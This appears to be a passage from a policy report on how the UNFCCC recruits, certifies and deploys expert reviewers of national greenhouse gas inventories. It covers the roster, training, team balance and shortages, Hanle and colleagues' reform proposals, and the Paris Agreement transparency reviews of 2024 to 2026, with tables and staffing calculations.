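Being on the roster, being certified and being an active reviewer are different, so a count of one can give a false impression of the others. The roster lists the experts governments have nominated. Certification, which the secretariat calls eligibility, normally also requires passing the examination. UNFCCC's *Training Programmes for the Review of Information submitted by Annex I Parties* requires new reviewers to be nominated, complete the training and pass the examination before they can be invited to a review. By August 2019, 773 people had taken the basic course and 414 were eligible to review inventories. An expert becomes active only by accepting an invitation and carrying out the review.

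When the secretariat rewrote the basic course, experienced reviewers did not have to take the new examination, so some could keep reviewing under the 2006 IPCC methods without being tested on them. Looking ahead to the Paris Agreement, the secretariat wrote that all experts should ideally take any new examination, but that requiring this might leave too few reviewers.

Once the engineer has passed, the secretariat decides whether to put her on a team, and it may not need another specialist in industrial processes that year. If it invites her, her employer has to release her for the review week and give her time to draft afterwards. The secretariat pays for her trip, as it does for other experts from non-Annex I countries and from the former communist countries in Annex I. Other Annex I governments pay for their own experts, so a finance ministry in one of those countries can keep a certified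 reviewer at home by refusing the travel money, even though the focal point approved the nomination years earlier. The Party under review has less influence over the choice, because neither set of guidelines lets it veto individual reviewers.

The last step was to sign UNFCCC's *Agreement for expert review services*, which became compulsory for every team member in 2004. According to UNFCCC, the secretariat drafted it in consultation with lead reviewers. The engineer accepted its secrecy rules and promised to work objectively, disclose any potential conflict of interest and base her review on the agreed reporting guidelines and IPCC methods. She also promised to do everything in her power to meet the deadlines and to warn her colleagues as soon as possible if she could not.

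### Who could review whom

Both sets of guidelines required the secretariat to choose experts who together had the skills to review every sector of the inventory and, for Kyoto reviews, the country's national system and its emission allowances. Subject to that, the secretariat aimed for a balance between experts from Annex I and non-Annex I countries across all the teams combined, so most members of a single team could come from one group. It also had to make every effort to spread places geographically within each group and, where possible, to include someone fluent in the language of the country under review. Each year it reported to the Convention's scientific advisory body on how it had applied the rules on skills and balance.

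The 2005 and 2014 guidelines did not set a team size. For the guidelines that governments revised in 2002, UNFCCC (2002) proposed a normal team of six experts for a country visit, with one for each of five sectors and a generalist who knew the whole inventory process. A centralized review would have twelve experts for up to six inventories, with two for each sector and two generalists. With six inventories in a five-day week, each pair would have had less than a day for its sector of each inventory, while an expert on a country visit had the whole week for one. The 2014 guidelines lowered the usual maximum to four inventories, which would give a team of the same size a day and a quarter for each.

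The 2002 proposal also limited the number of newcomers. Each visiting team would include one. A centralized review team could have up to five, each working on a sector alongside an experienced reviewer. The team would have two people for each of five sectors, so every pair could include a newcomer.

Reviewers could not review their own country or any Party that had nominated or funded them, but this rule did not cover rivalry between countries. The engineer could join the team even if her country competed with the Party under review in the cement trade, unless she disclosed a conflict of interest that ruled her out. The guidelines also did not prevent two governments' experts from reviewing each other's inventories in the same year, which might tempt both to be lenient.

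Reviewers served in a personal capacity, which was supposed to keep governments out of the findings. But the engineer returned after the review to a ministry that controlled her career, and nobody outside the ministry could easily tell whether a superior had spoken to her beforehand. The main protection against such influence was that no member of the team could settle a finding alone.

The Kyoto rules were stricter when a country applied to regain its suspended right to trade emission allowances. The secretariat then had to exclude from the new review team everyone who had taken part in the review that led to the suspension. This protected the country from reviewers who might want to defend their earlier judgement.

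### The lead reviewers

Every team had to have one lead reviewer from an Annex I country and one from outside the group, which was the only balance the rules guaranteed. An expert from a developing country therefore helped direct each review of an industrialised country's inventory, although developing countries' own inventories faced no such review at the time.

The secretariat chose lead reviewers from the government nominees on the roster. The criteria in UNFCCC's 2003 decision, which the Kyoto Parties adopted unchanged in 2005, required:

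- extensive experience of preparing inventories or managing the national arrangements for them;
- participation in at least two reviews, including one country visit;
- a strong understanding of the whole inventory, and preferably expertise in one sector;
- proficiency in the reporting and review guidelines and knowledge of the IPCC's methods;
- enough English to communicate with the team and the Party;
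- passes in the three Kyoto examinations, and completion of the courses on confidential information and on consensus.

Management experience was desirable but not required. The engineer could complete the two required reviews quite quickly, but might take much longer to gain "extensive experience" at home. The English requirement would exclude some very good technicians.

Under the Kyoto guidelines, lead reviewers followed the review's progress and handled the questions to the Party. Before the review, they wrote a short work plan and checked that everyone had the necessary documents. They also gave technical advice and made sure the team looked first at the most important sources. The 2014 guidelines left out the work plan. Under them, lead reviewers were to give priority to problems from earlier reviews, and they shared the editing of the final report with the secretariat.

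Sending questions through the lead reviewers stopped a Party from receiving six versions of the same question, but it also slowed specialists down. Under the 2002 proposal, an engineer could have directly contacted the official who compiled a Party's cement figures only if the Party agreed, and she would have had to share what she learned with the team.

Lead reviewers did not have to be experts in every sector. When the secretariat updated the Kyoto courses in 2016, lead reviewers had difficulty with a requirement to pass a technical course on land use. In its 2019 paper, the secretariat noted that nobody expected them to take over reviewing areas outside their expertise, and suggested special courses for them instead.

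Kyoto lead reviewers served for two or three years. Half of the first group received two-year terms and half received three-year terms, so that they would not all leave at the same time. The 2014 guidelines set no term for lead reviewers.

### Disagreement within a team

If the engineer thought that the clinker factor was too low but a lead reviewer accepted the Party's explanation, the rules provided no vote to settle the disagreement. The service agreement required team members to work cooperatively towards a consensus, especially with the lead reviewers and colleagues in the same sector. If they could not agree, lead reviewers from other teams were to help them reach a consensus. The secrecy rules allowed this, since reviewers could discuss an unfinished review with other lead reviewers when necessary.

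Confidential data made outside help harder to use. If the dispute was about the clinker producer's confidential output, an outside lead reviewer would have to advise on a calculation without seeing one of its two inputs, because the code of practice kept that figure within the review team and the secretariat.

The outside lead reviewers could not impose a decision either. The elements of the service agreement that governments approved do not cover what happens if the team still disagrees. The need for consensus probably makes findings more cautious, because a reviewer who wants a stronger criticism has to persuade colleagues who would be content with a weaker one.

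### Annual meetings

Two teams could each reach a consensus and still treat the same problem differently. For example, one might accept plant data without a description of how the plants sampled their limestone, while the other recommended a correction. In 2003 the Parties asked the secretariat to organise meetings of lead reviewers to develop a common approach, and the 2014 guidelines made the meetings annual. The secretariat summarises issues from recent reviews, and the lead reviewers discuss how teams should handle them.

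At these meetings, lead reviewers also guide the secretariat as it develops the report templates and review software that every team uses. Every five years, a group of them assesses the standard comparisons that the secretariat runs on each inventory, including the kind that would flag an implied clinker factor of 0.45. Lead reviewers can also suggest changes to the review process in an annual report to the scientific advisory body. Their advice led the secretariat, for example, to let candidates use their notes in the sector examinations from 2019.

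But UNFCCC acknowledged in 2019 that the basic course had fallen behind the approaches that lead reviewers were recommending. A newcomer could pass the examination and then have to learn from the lead reviewers, during her first review, a practice different from the one in the course. The secretariat's refresher seminars, held alongside the meetings, do not solve this problem because they reach experienced reviewers rather than newcomers.

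### Peers or professionals

All these arrangements rest on a choice to use government nominees who review for a few weeks a year, rather than a permanent staff of professional reviewers. The climate documents contain evidence on both options, but the comparison that follows is this report's argument, not a finding of any one document.

Governments accept review more easily when peers carry it out. A country that opens its records to foreign officials knows that its own officials can examine other countries' records, and developing countries have a real share in directing the work. Industrialised countries would probably accept annual reviews less readily from a body in which they had no people. But governments already let the secretariat's permanent staff run the first checks, hold confidential documents and edit reports, so they accept professionals in some roles. These staff do not sign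 the findings, and governments might be less willing to accept their involvement if they did.

Reviewers also learn from the work. An official who has spent a week questioning another country's cement data will probably document her own more carefully. The secretariat found that experts from Annex I and non-Annex I countries benefited from training together, and some Annex I governments have used the basic course to train staff who would not serve as reviewers. This use of the course slightly weakens the case for using peers as reviewers, because it shows that officials can gain some of the knowledge without joining a team. Governments could also second staff to a professional body for a year, but a small body could take only a few at a time, while the peer system gives many officials practice on real inventories.

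Governments pay the reviewers' salaries, so the UN pays mainly for travel, training and the staff who support the teams. This saves the UN money, but part of the cost moves to the ministries that lend the reviewers and does not appear in the UN's accounts. Turnover adds to the cost, since each newcomer needs a course, an examination and an experienced partner. A summary by IISD (2014), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, called the review process very resource-intensive and mentioned growing pressure on the secretariat.

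The same summary reported a shortage of available experts, which is the best practical argument for a permanent staff. A rough calculation shows how large it might have to be. Suppose that 40 inventories arrive each year, that teams of six visit eight of the countries, and that teams of twelve review the other 32 inventories in groups of four:

Places on visiting teams = 8 × 6 = 48

Places on centralized teams = (32 ÷ 4) × 12 = 96

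Total = 48 + 96 = 144 places

If each place takes three weeks of preparation, review and drafting, the total is 432 weeks of work, or about ten full-time reviewers working 43 weeks a year. The system would need more reviewers than that, because all the inventories are due on 15 April and the work would not be spread evenly over the year. Still, a few dozen professionals could plausibly do the work for which the peer system needs a much larger pool.

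A permanent staff would also be more independent of individual governments, because no focal point could keep a critic off the roster and no ministry could punish a reviewer when she returned to her job. But a staff of ten would have at most two reviewers for each sector, so the same people would judge every country's cement figures each year. That would defeat the purpose of changing the teams, and a government that wanted a favourable finding would know whom to approach. The staff would also depend on a budget that the same governments approve. Long contracts and a protected budget would help, but governments would have to agree to both.

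Professionals would probably be more consistent, since two people in one office can compare notes more easily than experts on different continents who meet once a year. But if the only two cement specialists misunderstood how kiln dust affects emissions, every country's review would contain the same mistake. A peer team from another background would be more likely to notice it.

While inventories had few consequences, it made sense to rely on peers for the benefits of learning and consent. The case for professionals became stronger under the Kyoto Protocol, when a finding could affect a country's right to trade emission units. A compromise would have been to employ only the lead reviewers permanently. Each team would then have had experienced leaders with time for the work, and governments would still have supplied most of the reviewers.

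In 2001 the Parties asked for options for employing lead reviewers. The secretariat set these out, with their costs and working arrangements, in UNFCCC's *Terms of service for lead reviewers* (2002). UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its eighth session* (2003) shows that the subject was on the agenda at New Delhi in autumn 2002. Under the terms that the Kyoto Parties adopted in 2005, lead reviewers stayed in their home countries and travelled only for meetings and reviews.

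## Reviewer numbers and national balance, 2005–2023

Governments relied on nominees instead of permanent staff, so the reviews worked only if enough nominees accepted invitations each year. By 2008 it was already doubtful that enough would. In UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories from Parties* (2008), the secretariat counted 481 inventory experts on the roster but thought it could use only about 140 of them. It warned that complete teams were harder to put together every year and that it might have to defer some countries' reviews. Lead reviewers estimated that they needed more than 40 new colleagues.

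After the secretariat appealed for nominations, governments sent more names. The roster had grown to 904 names by the time of UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories from Parties* (2013) and to 1,147 in October 2017, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2018). The number of people who carried out reviews did not grow with it. The last column below comes from UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2020), except for the number of certified experts, which is the secretariat's count from August 2019.

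| | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory experts on the roster | 481 | 904 | 1,147 | – |
| Certified experts | about 140 | 362 | 519 | 414 |
| Experts who served | 119 | 175 | 132 | 142 |
| – from Annex I Parties | 77 | 105 | 79 | 91 |
| – from non-Annex I Parties | 41 | 67 | 53 | 51 |
| Parties that supplied them | 56 | 69 | 57 | 60 |
| Inventories reviewed | 41 of 41 | 44 of 44 | 23 of 44 | 25 of 44 |

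The 2008 total includes one expert from the International Energy Agency, and the two groups for 2013 add up to three fewer than the total. Four of the 2020 reviewers listed under Annex I came from Georgia, which is not an Annex I Party. The 2020 total of 142 is higher than the 133 invited experts who did not decline, so it probably counts some people twice. The drop from 519 certified experts to 414 is hard to interpret because the first figure covers people who had passed every examination for Kyoto reviews, while the second covers those eligible for reviews under the Convention, which should be the larger group. Governments may have removed old names between the two counts.

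The numbers above are for inventory reviews. In August 2019, another 455 certifications covered reviews of industrialised countries' other climate reports, and 532 covered the analysis of developing countries' biennial update reports. Some people held more than one certification, so adding these two figures to the inventory figure would overcount the experts.

### Late and missing reviews

In 2008 the secretariat said it usually published most review reports on time. In the 2012 round it missed the deadline for 41 of 43 reports, and 16 of them were at least 18 weeks late. A delay does most harm when it runs past the following 15 April, because the country has to submit its next inventory by then and cannot use the review's advice in it. Only 16 of the 43 reports came out within a year of the submission deadline, compared with eight in the 2011 round.

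From 2017 many inventories had no expert review. The unusually heavy 2016 round had produced reports on two years' inventories and used up some of the money for 2017, so the secretariat could afford to review only 22 of the 44 inventories that year. Its regular budget for 2018–2019 then covered one review per country every two years, and donations did not pay for the rest. In 2017 and 2018 the secretariat still ran its own initial check on every inventory it received, but in 2020 it published the results for only 26.

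The number of reviewers fell after 2013 at least partly because the secretariat had fewer reviews to staff, so the fall does not necessarily mean that fewer experts were willing to take part. The secretariat put more people on each review, although the total fell, with about three reviewers per inventory in 2008, four in 2013 and almost six in 2018 and 2020. A larger share of reports was also on time in the smaller rounds. The secretariat published 14 of the 22 reports from 2017, and 14 of the 24 from 2019, before the next inventories were due. But fewer countries received timely advice than in the 2012 round.

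### How a long roster can leave teams short

In 2018 the secretariat invited 220 experts. Of these, 67 declined and another 21 could come only on certain dates or on dates other than those offered. The secretariat could not easily replace them from the rest of the roster, because each seat on a team calls for a particular skill. UNFCCC gave a breakdown of the 414 certified experts in 2019:

| Sector | Annex I | Non-Annex I | Total |
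|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| Industrial processes and product use | 43 | 25 | 68 |
| Agriculture | 35 | 29 | 64 |
| Land use and forestry | 62 | 25 | 87 |
| Waste | 29 | 23 | 52 |
| Not specified | 39 | 27 | 66 |

The totals add up to more than 414, presumably because some experts qualified in several sectors.

Waste had the fewest specialists. In 2018 the secretariat needed one waste expert for each of ten country visits, and at least two for each of three centralized and two desk reviews. If it had reviewed all 44 inventories in the same way, and if waste experts had declined as often as others did that year, the sums would have been:

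Waste experts needed for 23 inventories = (10 × 1) + (5 × 2) = 20

Waste experts needed for 44 inventories = 20 × 44 ÷ 23 = about 38

Certified waste experts who would accept = 52 × 0.7 = about 36

So a roster of more than a thousand names could have slightly too few waste experts to fill the waste seats for one full round. Some of the 66 experts with no recorded sector may have known about waste, and a few people could have served twice. But the calculation also assumes that the secretariat could reach everyone and that all were free during the same two months of autumn.

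The secretariat did not have enough reviewers in the 2013 round. For one centralized review, it invited 23 experts and ended up with 13. Some experts withdrew from other reviews at very short notice. On one country visit, the secretariat found no replacement, so a member of the team had to review a second sector.

### Why experts did not take part

The work takes weeks, and Hanle and colleagues point out that nobody pays the experts or their employers for it. They add that many experts "disappear" once the review week is over. The rest of the team then has to finish the report, which often delays it. In 2008 the secretariat noted that experts were paid for similar work on the clean development mechanism, a Kyoto scheme that issued credits for emission-cutting projects in developing countries. It suggested that governments consider paying inventory reviewers too.

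Employers also needed these experts for other work. Officials who understand inventories often take part in climate negotiations too, and from 2014 the secretariat needed many of the same specialists to review other climate reports. The share of invited experts who declined rose from 17 per cent in 2013 to 25 per cent in 2016 and 30 per cent in 2018. It was still 27 per cent in 2020, when all reviews took place remotely. This suggests that lack of time was a bigger obstacle than travel, although the COVID-19 pandemic will have given some experts other reasons to decline.

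A lack of travel money kept some reviewers away. Greece sent no reviewers in 2008 because of funding problems. Experts from Annex I countries asked the secretariat for exceptional funding 12 times before the 2013 round and 13 times before the 2018 round. Most of the 2013 requests came from former communist countries, which suggests that the support the guidelines offered those countries did not reach everyone. Experts who left government service often lost their sponsor. According to Hanle and colleagues, many well-qualified people from Annex I countries stopped reviewing for this reason.

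Many names on the roster were also out of date because experts had changed jobs or retired and their governments had not removed them. Even recent entries could be out of date. In 2013 the secretariat wrote to almost everyone nominated since July 2011 to offer training, and many did not reply or had contact details that no longer worked.

The most complex sectors were the hardest to staff. The secretariat preferred to have three energy experts in each centralized review, but in 2008 five of the eight reviews had only two. In 2013 it could provide a third expert on land use and forestry for only three of the eight reviews. On the advice of the lead reviewers, it later stopped appointing forestry experts as lead reviewers, presumably to keep them free for their own sector.

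Language further limited the choice of reviewers. In 2013, seven of the 44 countries wrote their main inventory report in Russian, French or Spanish, so the secretariat needed people who could read those reports and also work in English. A reviewer who could not read Russian might still check the tables in an inventory written in Russian, but could not follow the explanation of the methods.

The reviews therefore depended on a core of veterans. In 2008, 16 experts each took part in two or more reviews. Hanle and colleagues describe serious "reviewer fatigue" among these veterans, but acknowledge that their evidence is what experts say in the corridors during review weeks. The secretariat's figures do show few newcomers. By 2018, 503 people had reviewed an inventory since 2000, and by 2020 the total was only 523.

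### Who is nominated, who serves and who leads

Non-Annex I countries supplied 39 per cent of the inventory experts on the roster in 2008 and a majority, 54 per cent, in 2017. But they make up more than three-quarters of the Convention's Parties, so the average industrialised country still had far more nominees than the average non-Annex I country.

The non-Annex I share was lower among certified experts, at 41 per cent in 2019. The obstacles described earlier, such as the cost of a second attempt at the examination, probably explain much of the difference. Among those who served, the non-Annex I share was 34 per cent in 2008, 38 per cent in 2013, 40 per cent in 2018 and 36 per cent in 2020. These figures are close to the share among certified experts. Certified experts from non-Annex I countries therefore serve nearly as often as others, and the main loss seems to occur before certification.

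Even when the two groups are balanced, each can rely heavily on a few countries. In 2018, Brazil and China provided 14 of the 53 non-Annex I reviewers, and only 27 of the roughly 150 non-Annex I countries provided any. In 2020, the United Kingdom, Belgium, Japan, Brazil and Turkey filled 42 of the 142 places. Hanle and colleagues, who counted inventory reviews together with reviews of some other reports, similarly found that 73 Parties had no expert on any team over three years.

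The countries that sent no reviewers included industrialised ones whose own inventories needed reviewing. Fourteen Annex I Parties supplied none in 2018, and 11 in 2020. Cyprus, Iceland and Monaco had not nominated anyone. The secretariat had complained in 2008 that it could "hardly be considered normal practice" for experts from some countries to serve repeatedly while others sent none.

Lead reviewers are the only group with equal numbers from Annex I and non-Annex I countries, because the rules require it. There were 15 from each in 2018 and 10 from each in 2020. Since fewer non-Annex I experts serve, a larger share of them have to lead. If the 2018 totals include lead reviewers, 28 per cent of non-Annex I reviewers led a team that year, compared with 19 per cent of Annex I reviewers. Lead reviewers said in 2013 that leading a team while reviewing a sector left them little time to coach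 newcomers, so requiring equal numbers of leaders puts an extra load on the smaller non-Annex I group.

Equal numbers of lead reviewers also do not guarantee balance in the specialised work. By 2019, 15 experts had passed the updated examinations for reviewing forestry accounts under the Kyoto Protocol, all of them from Annex I countries. A lead reviewer from a developing country could therefore direct a team that depended on an Annex I expert for its forestry findings.

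### Nationality, experience and findings

These counts cannot show whether a team with different members would have reached different conclusions. The secretariat warned in 2008 and 2013 that the shortage could affect the quality and detail of reviews, but it gave no measurement of this effect.

There is better evidence that teams were inconsistent. Since 2015, for example, Annex I countries have been allowed to leave out sources whose emissions fall below a certain threshold. Hanle and colleagues reported that efforts to make teams apply this rule consistently were still under way three years later. We can't tell from this example whether nationality, experience or unclear guidance caused the differences.

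In reviews of industrialised countries' other climate reports, secretariat staff and lead reviewers found that newcomers needed a lot of guidance on applying the rules and drafting to the required standard, which sometimes slowed the whole team. It is reasonable to expect something similar in inventory reviews. But if colleagues correct a newcomer's draft, inexperience may slow the team without changing the published findings.

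A simple comparison of findings by reviewers' nationality would be misleading because the secretariat doesn't assign reviewers at random. Russian speakers are more likely to review inventories written in Russian. If their reports contained more criticism, the cause might be the inventories rather than the reviewers. A fairer test would give the same inventory to two teams with different members and compare their findings before either team saw the other's. That would take twice as many experts, and the system already has trouble filling one team. The case for national balance doesn't depend entirely on such a test, since governments may also want balance in order to trust sound findings.

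### Remedies and their results

Training had the clearest effect. The number of reviewers rose from 126 in 2011 to 157 in 2012, 38 of them new, and to 175 in 2013, 34 of them new. The secretariat held two rounds of the taught course in 2013, the second with money from donor governments. Of the 39 people who began the first round, 34 sat the examination and only 19 passed.

Only eight newcomers joined reviews in 2018 and nine in 2020. About half as many inventories were under review, so newcomers had fewer chances to gain experience. Cutting the number of reviews eased the immediate shortage of reviewers but may have worsened the later one, when the veterans retire.

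Centralized reviews reduced travel and organisation but did little to reduce reading, since someone still had to go through every inventory. According to Hanle and colleagues, a team of 11 covered seven countries in 2001. Teams covered an average of four or five countries in 2008, four in 2013 and three in 2018. The secretariat gave each team fewer countries, in line with the lead reviewers' view that experts needed more time for each one.

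Country visits became much rarer after 2007, when the secretariat organised 36 for the first Kyoto reviews. There were seven in 2008, 11 in 2013, ten in 2018, six in 2019 and none in 2020. A visit normally needed six experts for one inventory. A centralized team in 2018 might have had 15 experts for three inventories, or five for each, so by then replacing a visit with a centralized review saved the work of only about one expert.

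Centralized reviews could also make confidential data harder for reviewers to see, since host countries often showed such data to visiting teams. In 2013, 17 Parties sent the secretariat information they had designated as confidential, 12 of them for centralized reviews. The secretariat noticed that some countries were claiming confidentiality for more categories than before. It also found that centralized teams had great difficulty reviewing an estimate when the country did not send data to explain it.

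Desk reviews cost even less than centralized ones, but experts disliked them because they received no daily allowance and had to put off their regular work while sitting in their usual office. The secretariat used desk reviews for only about four inventories a year.

Paying the travel costs of developing-country experts helped them take part and probably raised their share of reviewers, but that share never exceeded about 40 per cent in the years shown. The funding did not help experts who had failed the examination or whose employers would not release them.

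### The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's proposals

Hanle and colleagues published their 2019 critique through the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a non-profit organisation that trains emissions specialists. They expected the first round of Paris Agreement reviews to need about three times as many experts as the climate reviews of 2017–2018, and about 98 secretariat staff to support the teams instead of 25. They thought simply enlarging the existing system would not work.

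Their most radical proposal was to end governments' near-monopoly on nominations by letting individuals and recognised observer organisations put names forward too. Candidates would have to show technical qualifications, pass the training and sign an agreement to carry out a minimum number of reviews. Experts would be paid, at an estimated total cost of about US$4 million a year. The secretariat would tie payment to the whole review, so that an expert who stopped work after the review week would lose some of it. Countries that did not provide reviewers could contribute money instead, perhaps under a formula like the one for UN membership dues.

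The Institute's paper also suggested ways to reduce the work. A standing group of experts could make a preliminary assessment of each country's report. A team of three to five would then investigate further and take responsibility for the findings. Teams could ignore immaterial faults and publish shorter reports.

Lead reviewers had discussed some of these ideas in 2013. They thought a fee might make more experts available but would not necessarily make reviews better or faster. Payment on completion partly addresses the concern about speed, but it does less for quality, because an expert could earn the fee with a quick and superficial review. The lead reviewers were more open to adding a standing group to the existing teams, and asked for further study.

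Fees would also have been hard to fund. Four million dollars is a small sum for nearly 200 governments, but they had left about half of the industrialised countries' inventories unreviewed each year, and fees would have had to compete for money with the reviews themselves.

Open nominations would bring in retired officials, academics and consultants whom no ministry now sponsors. Governments could also trust the findings less, especially if a campaigning organisation had nominated the reviewer. Consultants may have clients among the countries they review, so the secretariat would need stricter checks for conflicts of interest. The Institute has its own interest in wider training, since its former students made up more than 30 per cent of the roster.

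Letting countries pay instead of supplying reviewers would help with the budget, but it could make participation more uneven. A rich country might find it easier to pay than to release its best inventory specialist for three weeks. With that option, the 14 industrialised countries that supplied no reviewers in 2018 would have had even less reason to train any.

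## Reviewing every state under the Paris Agreement, 2024–2026

The Paris Agreement extended full expert review from 44 industrialised countries to nearly 200. Developing countries previously submitted biennial update reports, which experts analysed under separate rules. Now all Parties report under one set of rules, although the least developed countries and small island states may do so at their discretion. The first reports under these rules, called biennial transparency reports, were due by 31 December 2024.

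In each report, a review team checks the emissions inventory, the Party's progress towards its nationally determined contribution (its national climate plan) and, for developed countries, the money, technology and training they have given other countries. It reviews adaptation to climate change only if the Party asks. The team therefore includes experts in climate policy and finance as well as specialists in sources of emissions such as cement.

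### Reports received and reviewed

Jean (2026), in *TER implementation and outlook*, counted 133 reports received, 82 reviews completed and 37 scheduled as of 11 June 2026. Alma Jean leads the secretariat unit that plans the reviews. Her figures by year and format, with plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027, are:

| Format | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (tentative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-country | 3 | 40 | 42 | 10 |
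| Centralized, in Bonn | – | 7 | 16 | 52 |
| Centralized, for a group of countries | – | – | 4 | 8 |
| Desk | – | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 47 | 62 | 80 |

Of the 62 reviews for 2026, teams had completed 32 by June. A review counts as "completed" once its review week is over, even if the team is still writing its report (UNFCCC, *BTR review newsletter*, 2025). By the end of September 2025, teams had completed 40 reviews, but the secretariat had published only 11 reports.

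The delay matters because the second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC (2026) counted 91 developing countries that had submitted a first report by 31 May 2026, seven months before that deadline, and 17 published reviews of those reports. The other 74 countries had no published review to work from. Some had been through their review week, where they would have heard the main findings, but others were still waiting for a review team.

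Parties caused part of the delay. According to the secretariat in UNFCCC's *Webinar on the progress of ETF implementation under the Paris Agreement* (2026), 88 Parties met the 2024 deadline, but only 73 of them attached the inventory tables. The secretariat had to postpone some reviews until Parties completed or resubmitted their reports. By September 2025, 97 per cent of the countries in the group of Western European and other states had reported, compared with 38 per cent in Africa. According to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), 27 of the developing countries that had reported by 5 June 2026 were least developed countries or small island states.

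### Experts certified and experts who served

*How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (Global Issues, 2025) reported 1,700 certified review experts in June 2025. The secretariat counted fewer eligible experts, surveying 707 about their availability for early 2025, 1,118 for autumn 2025 and 1,307 for February to May 2026. The 1,700 figure may count certificates rather than people, or include people who had not passed every examination they needed.

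Even on the lower count, the number of eligible experts almost doubled in a year. The number who told the secretariat when they could serve grew more slowly, from 544 to 864, so their share fell from 77 to 66 per cent. Experts declined 28 per cent of invitations to join a team, about the same share as in the inventory reviews of 2018 and 2020.

In all, 295 people took part in the 50 reviews of 2024–2025. UNFCCC's regional figures add up to 379 places on the teams, so some people served more than once. Suppose that the 80 reviews planned for 2027 need as many places each, and that experts decline as often:

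Places per review = 379 ÷ 50 = about 7.6

Places in 2027 = 80 × 7.6 = about 610

Invitations needed = 610 ÷ 0.72 = about 850

That is almost exactly the number of experts who said they were available for spring 2026. The number actually needed should be lower, because one centralized team can review several countries. But the calculation treats all experts as interchangeable, when a finance specialist, for example, cannot review emissions estimates for cement plants.

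Experts from the Western European and other group filled 109 of the 379 places, and another 17 were listed under a heading that combined this group with Asia-Pacific. Latin America and the Caribbean filled 70, Asia-Pacific 71, Africa 56 and Eastern Europe 53. Three experts came from intergovernmental organisations. Only 31 places, or 8 per cent, went to experts from the least developed countries and small island states, which make up more than a third of the Parties.

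In the older inventory reviews, the difficulty had been certifying enough people from developing countries. By autumn 2025, the secretariat was instead reporting that a growing number of developed-country experts were declining to take part because they lacked funding or had other work. It said this limited its ability to assemble teams that met the composition rules.

Developing countries may also find it hard to release people to serve as reviewers. Many told the secretariat that they depended on a few trained specialists and on foreign consultants to write their own reports. In late 2026, those specialists will be finishing their countries' second reports while the secretariat is recruiting review teams for 2027.

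### Courses and examinations

The Paris training programme has five courses, which anyone may study online at any time. Only experts on the roster may sit the examinations.

| Course | Subject | Who must pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | Overview of the review | Everyone |
| B | Inventories: a general part and five sector parts | New inventory reviewers, for the general part and their own sector |
| C | Progress towards the national climate plan | Everyone who reviews this subject, for the first two parts; new reviewers also for policies or projections |
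| D | Support for developing countries | New reviewers of support |
| E | Adaptation | Reviewers of adaptation |

Experts count as experienced if they passed the corresponding older examination and took part in reviews under the Convention. An experienced inventory reviewer therefore has to pass only course A. A new specialist in industrial processes must pass three examinations: the overview, the general part on inventories and the sector part. Three is also the most that UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026) advises registering for at a time.

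The secretariat held five examination periods in 2024 and four in 2025. Registration for the third period of 2026 ran from 20 July to 2 August. Each period that UNFCCC describes has a two-week main window, a five-day gap and a ten-day window for resits. Candidates answer multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions, and usually do not have to travel. This removes much of the obstacle that led most candidates from non-Annex I countries to give up after failing under the older inventory programme.

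Early results suggest that general knowledge was easier to supply than sector expertise. By April 2024, according to UNFCCC, 223 new experts had passed the general part of the inventory course, but only 25 had passed one of the five sector parts and 33 another. The programme had only recently begun, and many sector specialists were veterans who did not need to take the exam, so these numbers may overstate the shortage.

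The new format also tests fewer of the skills a reviewer needs. A multiple-choice exam can show whether a candidate knows the difference between a recommendation and an encouragement, but not whether she can question an official about a cement plant and write a finding that her colleagues will accept. In the older inventory course, candidates rehearsed a review at a three-day seminar. The Paris programme offers a live online question-and-answer session before each examination period, and the secretariat planned to hold webinars and in-person practical sessions only if it had the money.

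### What the lead reviewers asked for

The lead reviewers noticed the same gap and, in UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), called for hands-on training to help new experts connect the courses with the practical work. They also asked the secretariat to find ways to include more newcomers in teams and give them more technical support. The meeting was held in Bonn in May 2026, and 87 of the 105 invited experts took part, 27 of them remotely. The previous meeting was entirely online, and 63 of the 83 invited experts took part, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025).

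Both meetings asked governments to release their experts from domestic duties for the whole review, including preparation and the final report. The request addressed a problem Hanle and colleagues described in 2019, that of experts who "disappear" after the review week. In May 2026 the lead reviewers also asked governments to keep their nominations up to date and to encourage experts to qualify in more than one subject. An expert who can review both the inventory and the climate plan could save the cost of another person's trip, but would have less time for each.

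Teams must still balance experts from developed and developing countries, the two groups that have replaced Annex I and non-Annex I. The main change is that teams need a wider range of skills. Lead reviewers must now also make sure that teams treat targets and finance consistently. The secretariat helps them through "knowledge hubs", small groups that answer teams' questions on particular subjects. In 2024–2025 the hubs advised 50 teams on about 300 difficult issues, and working groups of lead reviewers and other experts prepared common answers to the hardest ones.

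One example shows how exact these answers can be. Suppose a country uses the IPCC's simplest method for one of its most important sources because it can't afford a better one. Under the guidance of September 2025, the outcome depends on where it explains this:

- If the explanation is in its report, the team encourages it to use a better method.
- If it gives the explanation only during the review, the team recommends that it add the explanation to its next report, and also encourages a better method.
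- If it gives no explanation, the team recommends that it use a suitable method or document why it has not.

Such rules help two teams reach the same result if both know them. Other subjects were less settled. In 2026, the lead reviewers found that the first teams had identified and ranked countries' training needs inconsistently. The lead reviewers also could not agree on guidance for two questions about progress towards climate plans.

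Consistency will matter more if the Paris Agreement's compliance committee begins to use the findings. With a Party's consent, the committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies", but it still needs criteria for recognising them. Its co-chairs attended both meetings, and the lead reviewers agreed to use the recommendations in review reports to help. A government that might have ignored a recommendation about its clinker data could then have more reason to dispute it, because repeated recommendations might count against the government.

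### Money and the United States

In January 2026 the secretariat said that the planned reviews would cost more than their budget and that it could not meet requests for exceptional travel funding. It still aimed for 60 reviews that year. The lead reviewers asked developed countries, and others able to help, to give extra money and to pay for their own experts to take part.

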